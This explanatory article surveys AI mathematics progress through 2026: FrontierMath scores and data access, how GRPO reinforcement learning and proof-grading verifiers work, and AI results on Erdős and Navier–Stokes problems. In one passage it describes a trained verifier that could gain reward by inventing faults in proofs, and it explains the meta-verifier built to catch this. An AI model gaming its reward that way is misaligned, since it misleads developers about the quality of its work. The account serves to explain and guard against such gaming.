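Models from companies without OpenAI's data access have often matched or beaten OpenAI's models. In October 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think came within one problem of GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4, and Gemini 3 Pro then took the record. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 17% at its "xhigh" setting, just below Gemini's score, before the Pro version set a new record. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later scored close to 90% on both parts of the corrected benchmark.

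Privileged access wasn't necessary for high scores and can't explain the overall rise on FrontierMath. The comparison with competitors is less helpful for judging a particular OpenAI score, because a competitor could have the better model and still come second if access gave OpenAI a few extra points.

If OpenAI's models had relied on the answers, they should also have solved many problems that no other company's models could. In the combined runs from October 2025, Epoch AI found that 165 problems had been solved at least once, and that 140 of these had been solved by at least two of the six groups of runs. This is only moderate evidence against reliance on the answers, because three of the groups contained only OpenAI models. The main exception was the 14 problems that only ChatGPT Agent solved. Web search could plausibly explain these, but OpenAI ran the tests itself and Epoch AI only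 graded the answers, so it would be useful to know how many of the 14 were held out.

The scores that Epoch AI measured itself are therefore reasonably trustworthy as a record of which problems the models could solve. OpenAI may have a small advantage, especially in Tiers 1 to 3, so a lead of a few points over a competitor means little. OpenAI's 25% score for o3 deserves much less weight, because OpenAI ran the test itself and there was no held-out set to check the score against.

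### Funding and access in late 2026

OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the corrected benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Anyone comparing an OpenAI model with a competitor on FrontierMath therefore has to allow for the possibilities above.

Epoch AI also has sources of income other than OpenAI. Its biggest recent donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gave it $22.7 million for general support in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our Funding*. An earlier edition of that list names OpenAI as a collaborator on FrontierMath, not as a donor, and gives no amount. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* records a separate grant of $70,000 in March 2025, partly for the competition that provided the human baseline.

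AI companies also pay for some of the testing. xAI, which makes the Grok models, paid Epoch AI to evaluate Grok 4. Epoch AI says it signed no confidentiality agreement and would have published the result regardless. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, although technical errors affected eight of the 48 problems. Epoch AI published this result, as well as a score for o3 far below OpenAI's own, which suggests that a company's funding doesn't inflate its models' scores.

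Epoch AI has changed the terms for its newer benchmarks. It is the sole owner of FrontierMath: Open Problems, which it launched in July 2026, and any company can buy the programs that check the solutions. At the launch, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI was the only buyer. The problems have no known solutions for a model to memorise, but a developer can use a checking program to test any number of attempts or to reward a model during training. A buyer could also try all the problems privately and announce only its successes.

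Everyone has the same access to FrontierMath Erdős, the Lean-based test of 68 open problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says the problems and testing code are public. No solutions were known in August 2026, so a model whose training data ends before then can't have learned one. For later models, Epoch AI can leave out any problem solved before their training data ends and compare all models on the rest.

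Adamczewski and Bloom designed the benchmark partly to counter selective reporting, since companies tend to announce the open problems their models solve but not the ones they fail. Every model gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300, and Epoch AI reports the failures too. Epoch applied the budget strictly to an early version of GPT-6 Astra that it tested before release. Because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, the testing software used those of an older model, which were about half as high. Astra solved three problems, but one of the solutions had cost $405 at the actual prices. Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it, so Astra's official score was 3% instead of 4%.

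## Why does mathematics suit reinforcement learning?

Mathematics suits reinforcement learning because it offers a large supply of problems and a reliable way to check the results. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs only these two things. A program marks the model's answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely, without anyone showing the model how to solve the problem. This is the main reason to read the Olympiad and FrontierMath scores as progress in one unusually favourable field. How far that reading holds depends on whether the same training can work where checking is harder, and on whether it gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at what it could already do.

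### One round of training

A common form of this training is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One round works like this:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem. It chooses each token partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A verifier scores every attempt, for example with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.
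3. The training program compares each score with the average of the group. The result is called the attempt's advantage.
4. The program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Every token of an above-average attempt becomes a little more likely in its place, and every token of a below-average attempt a little less likely. A cap limits the size of each adjustment, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from an earlier version of itself.
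5. The adjusted model moves on to new problems.

An older method trained a second model, about as large as the first, to predict how well an attempt would score. GRPO instead uses the average score of a group of attempts at the same question, which saves a lot of memory and computing. DeepSeek used it to train a small model on about 144,000 school and competition questions, with 64 attempts per question. Another model, which DeepSeek had trained on automatic checks of the answers, scored the attempts. The small model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

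The advantage is a simple formula:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Each correct attempt is 0.75 above the mean and each wrong one is 0.25 below it, so the variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8 = 0.1875 and the standard deviation is √0.1875 = 0.433. A correct attempt therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact numbers depend on a convention. If the program divides by seven instead of eight to calculate the variance, the advantages become +1.62 and −0.54.

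A correct attempt has a larger effect when few attempts are correct. If one of eight attempts is correct, its advantage is +2.65. If six are correct, each has an advantage of +0.58, and the two failures have −1.73 each.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean, which makes the top of the fraction zero for every attempt. (The standard deviation is zero too, so programs add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The model learns nothing from the problem, despite using as much computing as on any other. It also learns nothing if all eight attempts succeed. The training therefore works only on problems that the model solves some of the time, and larger groups help only a little with very hard ones. If the model has one chance in 1,000 of solving a problem, a group of eight contains a success less than 1% of the time, and a group of 64 about 6% of the time.

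The basic method also assigns credit crudely, because every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. When a model makes a mistake but still reaches the correct answer, training reinforces the mistake too. *DeepSeekMath* reports that scoring each step separately worked better. But this requires judging each step, which is difficult even for people. According to the paper, about 20% of the labels are wrong in a well-known set of step-by-step judgements by trained annotators.

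### What can supply the reward

The training loop is the same with any verifier that checks the model's attempts, but the choice of verifier determines which problems developers can use and which bad habits the model can learn.

| Verifier | Cost | What it covers | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Almost nothing per check, once someone has found the answer | Problems with one definite answer | Rewards lucky guesses and bad reasoning; the key may contain errors |
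| Lean | Cheap, automatic checks, but someone or something must write the problem and the proof in Lean | Any statement and proof that can be put into Lean | The Lean statement may not match the intended problem |
| Model that grades proofs | Many runs of a large model per proof, plus expert marking to train it | Proofs in ordinary language | Misses errors, invents errors, or shares the proof writer's blind spots |

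*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) credits training against answer keys with bringing models, within about a year, to the top of contests that ask only for final answers. The paper also notes that many tasks, such as proving a theorem, have no final answer to compare. Models trained this way often wrote invalid proofs and judged proofs poorly, accepting some with obvious flaws. Mathematicians found unproved guesses in o3-mini's FrontierMath solutions, which one would expect if its training had rewarded only the answer.

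Lean removes the problem of bad reasoning because it accepts a proof only if every step follows. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature, describes the method behind Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, the best-known system trained with Lean. AlphaProof's training used 80 million Lean statements translated from about a million ordinary problems (Nature Asia, 2025). Many of them may be poor translations, but this probably does little harm during training, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that the system can try to prove or disprove. A mistranslation matters much more when someone wants the answer to a particular question.

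Practicing on variations of the 2024 contest problems also gave AlphaProof a way to learn when every attempt at the original problem failed. Some variations of a hard problem are easier than the original, so the system can solve a few of them and learn from those successes.

Lean's main weakness is that much current research relies on concepts nobody has yet defined in it, and a system can't use a concept in Lean until someone has defined it. According to Nature Asia, the AlphaProof researchers acknowledge that AlphaProof is limited on other kinds of difficult problem.

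### Training a model to grade proofs

A model can in principle grade any proof a mathematician could write, but it is hard to make its grading good enough to learn from. DeepSeekMath-V2 is a useful example because DeepSeek published its design as well as its scores.

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs and had an earlier model write solutions. Mathematicians marked a sample of these solutions, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a verifier that lists the faults in a proof and predicts the mark. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its mark and the expert's, so a verifier that gave 0.5 to a proof that deserved 0 would still receive half the reward.

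The verifier could still earn full reward by giving a bad proof a low mark and inventing faults to justify it. The researchers therefore had experts mark the verifier's reports as well, and trained a meta-verifier to check whether the listed faults were real and supported the mark. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, though this is the meta-verifier's own estimate. The verifier's marks stayed as accurate as before.

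With the verifier supplying the reward, DeepSeek trained a model to write proofs and to assess its own work. The proof's mark made up 76% of the reward and the quality of the self-assessment 24%. If the self-assessment is otherwise sound, the possible rewards include:

| Proof | Model's own verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1 |
| Minor gaps | Minor gaps | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
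| Minor gaps | Complete | 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50 at most |
| Fatal flaw | Fatal flaw | 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 |
| Fatal flaw | Complete | 0 |

Under these rules, a model that can't solve a problem scores higher if it admits it. Grading against an answer key doesn't reward this, because a wrong answer and an honest "no answer" both earn zero.

As the proof writer improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and experts took longer to mark its proofs. The researchers ran the verifier many times on each new proof and had the meta-verifier check the faults it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reports that gave the lowest mark, the proof received that mark. If it confirmed no reports of a fault, the proof counted as complete. The researchers threw out the remaining proofs or passed them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, automatic marks replaced all human ones, and in spot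 checks they agreed well with expert judgement.

Besides its gold-level score on the 2025 Olympiad problems, the finished model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked the final proofs, so these scores don't rely on the model's grading of its own work. Reaching them took a lot of computation. For each problem, the model began with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, making 4,096 checks before the first revision. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed all 64 checks. Even so, it failed to solve the hardest Olympiad-level problems.

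This is good evidence that a model's judgement can replace an answer key or Lean for contest proofs. Other results show how easily such judgement fails. NVIDIA's AI judges gave its 2026 Olympiad entry about two points too many, and Google researchers found that most of the hard proofs that passed Huang and Yang's AI verifier were completely wrong. A verifier's mistakes do more harm in training than in testing, because training rewards the model for any wrong proof the verifier accepts. DeepSeek added a second layer of checking to reduce this danger, and that layer is one reason its method costs so much more than an answer key.

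### The narrow-domain argument

Two essays from 2025 generalized these facts to explain where AI improves fastest. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's rule*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (not the Alexander Wei who led OpenAI's Olympiad work) proposed that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. In his account, the best tasks are those where everyone agrees on what makes a good solution, and where a check is fast, can run on many solutions at once, closely tracks real quality and can rank attempts. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued similarly in *Verifiability* that this kind of training automates tasks whose results can be verified, while ordinary software automates tasks a programmer can specify. The model must be able to start afresh, make many attempts and get an automatic reward for each. Karpathy used this to explain why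 AI was improving quickly in mathematics and programming but lagging in work that depends on strategy, context or common sense.

Mathematics fits this description about as well as any subject could:

- **Checks are cheap.** Comparing two numbers costs practically nothing, whereas a clinical trial costs millions and may still give an unclear result.
- **Practice problems are plentiful.** Developers can draw on decades of contests and textbooks and have a program produce endless variations. Nobody can produce new historical archives in the same way.
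- **The statement contains everything.** A solver needs no access to a laboratory and no knowledge of a client's unspoken wishes.
- **There is no waiting on the world.** A model can make thousands of attempts while a biologist waits for one culture of cells to grow. Alexander Wei told Sequoia Capital that the Physics Olympiad would be harder for a model than the mathematical one, because it has an experimental part.

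If the narrow-domain argument is right, we should expect this training method to produce rapid progress in mathematics, and that progress is weak evidence of progress in fields without these advantages. A model could go from failing school problems to solving Olympiad ones in two years without getting any better at, for example, judging which drug is worth a trial.

Not everything in mathematics is easy to practise, though. The supply of statements may be unlimited, but a model learns from a problem only if it succeeds some of the time, and such problems become scarcer as the model improves. Speed helps mainly with short problems. Noam Brown pointed out in the same interview that testing a model that thinks for 1,500 hours takes 1,500 hours. Running many copies at once gives more attempts but doesn't shorten any of them. There is also no verifier for whether a statement is worth proving.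 Brown agreed that coming up with interesting problems was still a challenge for the models, although he saw no fundamental barrier.

The argument is stronger as an explanation of why mathematics came first than as a forecast that other fields will stay behind. Programming, a major field, has most of the same advantages, since developers can run tests on code. Work in a field can also become easier to verify if someone builds a good simulator or grader. Ordinary proofs, for example, were hard to check automatically until models learned to grade them.

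### OpenAI's reply: general methods for tasks that are hard to verify

OpenAI's Olympiad team presented its result as evidence that reinforcement learning can work beyond tasks with easily verified answers. Alexander Wei told Sequoia Capital that earlier reinforcement learning had concentrated on verifiable rewards, and that the team was excited to see improvement on tasks that are hard to verify. The team chose ordinary language over Lean for this reason. Wei thought that informal reasoning applies to far more of the world than anyone could formalise, and that informal proofs pose the same difficulties as many other tasks. Brown did not claim that informal checking had overtaken formal checking, and thought a general model might work best alongside a specialised formal one.

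One objection is that proofs are not really hard to verify. Anyone with enough patience could translate a correct proof into Lean, so there is always a definite answer to whether a proof is valid. A developer might use formal checks during training and still end up with a model that writes ordinary prose. Even without formal checks, the model could have learned to recognise validity because it is so sharply defined. Success with proofs would then tell us little about tasks on which experts disagree after years of discussion.

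The objection is correct that a proof can be checked in principle, but training requires grading thousands of long, informal proofs a day, and until recently there was no reliable way to do that. DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that a company can train a gold-level model without using Lean or an answer key for the reward, so OpenAI's account is believable.

DeepSeek's method worked because experts could agree on how to mark a mathematical proof, point to its faults, and confirm a fault more easily than find one. Some other work has these features. For example, one reviewer can point to a statistical error in a medical paper and another can confirm it. But when researchers judge whether a question deserves a year of work, there may be no fault to point to and no agreed mark to learn from. The Olympiad result therefore supports extending the training to work that experts can judge within hours and with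 high agreement, but it gives much weaker support for extending it to other work.

We can't tell from what the team disclosed how far OpenAI's method went beyond this. In the interview, the team did not say what supplied the reward during training, or name the other hard-to-verify tasks where it had seen progress. If the model practised on proofs and another model graded them, the method may resemble DeepSeek's. If it became good at proofs by practising mostly on other kinds of work, the achievement would be much more general. The team's description of its techniques as general-purpose is compatible with both possibilities.

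### New ability or greater reliability?

Even within mathematics, researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model to solve problems it could never have solved before or makes it reliable at solving problems it could already solve occasionally.

*DeepSeekMath* gave an early hint of the second possibility. It compared the model before and after reinforcement learning by pass@N and by majority vote, which takes the most common answer among many attempts. Training improved the majority-vote score but not pass@N. For example, suppose a model gives the right answer in 30% of its attempts and the same wrong answer in 40%. If training raises the right answer to 50%, it wins the vote, but 64 attempts would almost certainly have included it before training. The paper concluded that training seemed to promote correct answers the model could already produce, not to improve its fundamental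 capabilities.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this much more widely in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a runner-up for a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving both versions up to hundreds of attempts per problem. If the training adds ability, the trained model should still be ahead when both have many attempts. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, with 128 attempts per problem, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems before reinforcement learning than after it. The pattern was similar in programming and in problems with pictures.

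In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. To see how both can happen, suppose the untrained model solves one problem in 20% of its attempts and another in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of its attempts and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 has risen from 11% to 45%, but its average pass@256 has dropped from nearly 100% to 50% because training removed a rare approach that worked on the second problem.

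The untrained models might have succeeded by guessing. Answers in the AIME, an American contest that Yue and colleagues used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. The researchers therefore read the models' working on the hardest problems they had solved. On a set of school problems, the untrained model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the figures were five of six and four of six, after leaving out one unclear case. Guessing doesn't seem to explain the result, although the AIME sample is tiny.

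Yue and colleagues also tried distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions. Distillation raised the score however many attempts the model was given, so the test can detect new ability.

The finding may not apply directly to the models of late 2026, because the experiments used small open models and fairly short training. Taking 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 helped slightly, and the researchers left open whether much larger training runs could produce models that overtake the untrained ones. Some later work is more favourable to reinforcement learning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which trained models did better once the test took account of reasoning quality, and another in which longer, carefully controlled training extended what a model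 could solve.

They attribute the limit to the group of failures described above. The problems that could teach a model something new are the ones it always fails, and its attempts at those have an advantage of zero. To address this, they first give the model 256 attempts at each problem to find the edge of its ability. They then pick 20 problems near that edge and train the model on a teacher's solutions to them. Finally, they run ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeat the cycle three times.

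Across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of contest problems, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the untrained models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The gain came after very few examples, but it doesn't refute Yue and colleagues, because the new ideas may have come from the teacher. If anything, the result for ordinary training supports them. Still, the gain suggests that the limit is a practical one. Once a model starts to solve harder problems, with help from a teacher or from easier variations like AlphaProof's, reinforcement learning can improve it further.

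The distinction between ability and reliability also becomes less clear on long problems. If Burnham's ten-step example had 30 steps, a model that got each step right half the time would succeed about once in a billion attempts. If training raised its reliability to 90% per step, it would succeed about 4% of the time. In practice, the trained model can do something the untrained one can't, even if the solution was always among the untrained model's possible outputs. Yue and colleagues similarly acknowledge that even random typing would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. Their test is informative because the untrained models succeeded within a realistic number of attempts, which they may not do on much longer problems.

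Outsiders can't run the same test on the models with the highest FrontierMath scores, because it requires the versions from before reinforcement learning, which the companies keep private.

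## Did contest and benchmark success lead to new mathematics?

AI systems have produced new mathematics, including some important results in 2026. It is harder to say how often they succeed, at what cost and with how much human help. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, Terence Tao complained in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that people announce AI's successes but not its failures and often leave out the costs. He added that it is unclear how much humans guided the AI and how much of a solution was already in the literature.

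The first widely publicised claim failed on this last point. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists the many hundreds of questions Paul Erdős left behind. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive posted that GPT-5 had solved ten of the problems listed as open. But "open" on the site means only that Bloom knows of no solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in forgotten papers, which is useful to mathematicians but isn't a discovery. The executive deleted the post (eWeek, *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*).

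### First Proof and the first open problems

A test called First Proof made this mistake much less likely. Its organisers, a group of leading mathematicians, took ten questions from their own research that they had already answered with short proofs but never published, so a model couldn't look up the proofs. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten with limited human supervision. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before the organisers solved them. After hearing from experts, OpenAI thought that at least five of its proofs were probably correct, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. OpenAI withdrew another proof that it had been confident about.

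In a second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves. Thirty referees marked the 39 resulting proofs without knowing their source, with two or three referees per proof. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing proof. That figure pools all four systems, so no single system can have solved more than seven. Adamczewski and Bloom suspect that such problems may already be too easy for current systems.

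Epoch AI turned to unsolved problems in January 2026 with the collection that became FrontierMath: Open Problems, and the first solution came in March. That solution was real progress, but on a narrow kind of question. Each problem asks for an object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that is hard to find but that a program can test. This makes answers easy to check, but it excludes most open problems, which ask for a proof of a general statement. Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of the problems have no solution because the object doesn't exist. In July it removed two problems because their programs couldn't recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

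### The unit distance problem

On 20 May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane. The result changed many mathematicians' minds.

A square grid of 100 × 100 points, spaced one unit apart, has 19,800 such pairs, or about two per point. A finer grid has more pairs per point. If the spacing is 1/5, two points are also one unit apart when one is three steps across and four steps up from the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Counting all the directions, a point in the middle of the grid has 12 partners, so a large grid has about six pairs per point. With a spacing of 1/65, such a point has 36 partners, which makes about 18 pairs per point. Erdős showed that the number of pairs per point can grow without limit as grids get finer and larger, though extremely slowly.

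He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, the maximum number of pairs stays below n to that power once n is large enough. The model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed exponent above 1, there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points in which the number of pairs exceeds n to that power.

OpenAI (2026) describes the problem as one of the best known in its field. The company said an unreleased, general-purpose model had found the disproof autonomously, but it did not disclose how many attempts or how much computing this took. Several mathematicians examined the proof before the announcement. Timothy Gowers called it a milestone. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said it was the first result produced autonomously by AI that excited him for its own sake and not as a sign of things to come. Jacob Tsimerman, also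 at Toronto, was impressed partly because he had once tried and failed to disprove the conjecture himself.

Bloom considers AI's solutions to the unit distance problem and two other Erdős problems a watershed in its ability to do meaningful research. All three problems were famous and had been the subject of many papers. His view carries weight because he had criticised the use of Erdős problems to measure AI. He and Adamczewski write that many of those AI had solved were obscure and needed only simple changes to well-known techniques.

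### Cheap proofs, missing citations

More results followed in the summer. On 19 July Levent Alpöge announced that Claude Fable 5 had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous statement about when systems of polynomial formulas can be reversed. Such a counterexample is easy to check with algebra software.

On 1 August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model also wrote Lean versions. Willison (2026), in a piece of the same title, reports a cost of less than $2,000 per solution, but notes that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it spent similar amounts on without solving them. If it solved one in ten, the cost per solution, including failed attempts, would be up to $20,000.

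Specialists soon criticized the papers. According to Scientific American, experts said that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. OpenAI had claimed that none of the problems had seen progress on its main result for at least a decade. The proofs are less original than they first appeared, though the missing citations don't make them wrong. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that one of the other papers explains routine material at length and introduces its crucial idea deep in the text as if it were obvious. He also had a Lean proof, but said it gave him no understanding.

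Use of the models was also spreading beyond the companies that made them. Epoch AI found that 25% of the mathematics preprints posted to the main online archive in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April. Only 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of the increase may come from authors becoming more willing to mention AI.

### FrontierMath Erdős: a fixed list and a fixed budget

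FrontierMath Erdős is the best available evidence of how often a model succeeds, because Adamczewski and Bloom chose all 68 problems in advance and reported every failure. Bloom picked them from the 652 still unsolved on his site in August 2026, taking only problems for which a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. According to Epoch AI, he estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before then.

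Each model had one attempt at each problem, limited to 72 hours and the $300 budget. It could write programs, use algebra software, delegate work to copies of itself and search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, but it had no internet access. A disproof in Lean counted as much as a proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

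Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets and different settings. Astra solved five problems at least once across all attempts, which cost over $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the original run. In the table, a graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and a tree is a connected graph without loops.

| Problem | Question | Astra's answer | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
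|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If every subset of n whole numbers has a different sum, must the largest number be at least a fixed fraction of 2ⁿ? | No | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Can a graph need infinitely many colours, however close its finite parts are to needing only two? | No, three are enough if the parts are close enough | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | As n grows, must the number of primes that divide sums of two of n numbers outgrow log n? | Yes, it is at least a fixed multiple of √n | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
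| 548 | Does a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 lines contain every tree with k points? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | For every fraction α from 1 up to 2, is there a two-colourable graph that n points can avoid with at most about nᵅ lines? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, asks how small the largest of n positive whole numbers can be if every subset has a different sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 meet this condition, as do 3, 5, 6 and 7, which have a slightly smaller maximum. Before Astra, the best general construction brought the maximum down to about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that the maximum can fall below any positive percentage of 2ⁿ, whereas Erdős had believed that some positive percentage was the limit. The proof doesn't establish how many numbers such a set needs.

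Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, shows that a famous problem can have a short solution that people missed. Bloom calls Astra's proof "surprisingly short and elegant". It counts the same thing in two ways:

1. Take a graph with n points and m lines. Put the points in some order and count the lines that end at the first one. Repeat this for all n! orders and add up the counts. Each point comes first in (n − 1)! orders and each line has two ends, so the total is 2m(n − 1)!.
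2. Suppose the graph does not contain a certain tree with k points. An induction argument then shows that the total is at most (k − 2)n!. This is the inventive step.
3. Together, these give 2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!, so m is at most (k − 2)n/2. Any graph with more lines must contain the tree.

Bloom thinks the proof of Problem 571 is the hardest of the five, and expects mathematicians to need some time to understand how it relates to earlier work.

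The scores of 3% and 0% alone are too close to rank the models. If two equally good models solved two problems between them, the same model would have solved both about half the time. But Astra solved Problems 74 and 126 in all ten of its attempts, while the other four models solved neither. That suggests a real difference, at least on these two problems.

### What explains the gap between 97.6% and 3%?

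Astra also solved 97.6% of FrontierMath Tier 4, but few of Bloom's open problems. The most basic difference is that Tier 4 problems have known answers, while existing methods may not be enough to solve an open problem. Most of Bloom's problems have received a great deal of attention for decades, and he chose the ones that looked hardest and most interesting. They also require a complete proof instead of just a final answer.

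Lean makes the second test harder still, because a model may find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it. In the unit distance case, the ordinary proof was 18 pages long, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof used a deep theorem missing from Lean's standard library. At least three of Astra's five solutions were short or elementary. This may be because Lean blocked solutions that need heavy theory, but elementary arguments may also just be easier to find.

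The $300 budget probably explains less. Epoch AI made two to five attempts at each of 56 of the 63 problems that Astra never solved, and all 172 attempts failed. Much larger budgets could still make a difference, since OpenAI's effort on the Navier–Stokes problem cost roughly ten thousand times as much as one attempt here.

Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the difficulty of open problems, and 3% is best read as a lower bound on the mathematics that Astra could do for that money. Having experts mark its informal proofs of the same 68 problems would give a better estimate. Formalization is also quickly becoming easier. Quanta Magazine reports that a swarm of Anthropic's agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, a result announced in early September, and that by November the company could do it in 30 hours.

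### Which Navier–Stokes problem did OpenAI solve?

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density, the main equation is:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f any outside force. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. The terms on the right are the effects of pressure, friction and the outside force. Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call a blowup. Real fluids consist of molecules and can't do this, so a blowup has no immediate practical consequences.

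The Clay Mathematics Institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements as a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Statements A and B say that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, in unlimited space and in a repeating box respectively. Statements C and D say that a flow can blow up in those settings under some smooth outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove C and D, which satisfies the official wording but doesn't rule out A or B.

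Allowing a force changes the task because a mathematician can write down a flow that blows up and use the equation to calculate the force that would produce it. Normally that force becomes infinite too. OpenAI's proof describes a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches while its core shrinks and speeds up. The acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms all grow without limit, but they cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth. According to Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI*, mathematicians disagreed over the result because someone had to design the force to cause the breakdown. For many of them, the main question was whether a fluid could break down without an applied force.

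### Ten thousand agents and their managers

OpenAI began its attempt on 1 September 2026, after hearing a rumour that others had solved two Millennium problems. It used a model in training only since 28 August. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the company tried all six remaining Millennium problems, and quotes Noam Brown as saying that the team didn't expect to solve any.

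No one at OpenAI claims to have supplied the mathematical argument, but people chose where to look and which partial successes to build on. They gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents and set easier questions, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. About 100 agents answered that question in about 50 hours. The team then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. It also used OpenAI's Codex software to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

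The agents finished after about 88 hours, and Astra took another 17 to formalize the proof. The successful group had around 10,000 agents working at once, which would amount to about 100 years of continuous work if all of them had worked for the full 88 hours. The effort on this problem used some 130 billion tokens, 56 times as many as NVIDIA used for its entire 2026 Olympiad entry. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

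The AI proof was a major advance, but it built on a strategy from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had spent years constructing blowups from an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved flow. They could make the combined flow blow up, but the combined force was too rough for the Clay problem. The remaining step was to make that force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official problem description, was thrilled by the solution and called the two men the heroes of the story.

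### The dispute over credit

Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published a proof of blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. He had found it with Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but collaborated with him privately. They had started from the same Spanish work and used models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and they had a Lean-verified proof by 22 August. They had planned to spend more time making the proof readable, but Buckmaster rushed it out because OpenAI had heard about it. He apologised that one of the papers was "AI slop".

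He wanted to know whether OpenAI's model had learned from the drafts that he and Alpöge had put into Codex, but he made no accusation. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before publication or accessed specific user data, but says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. It acknowledged that their result on the Euler equations with a force came first, and pointed out that its own Euler result was different because it involved no force.

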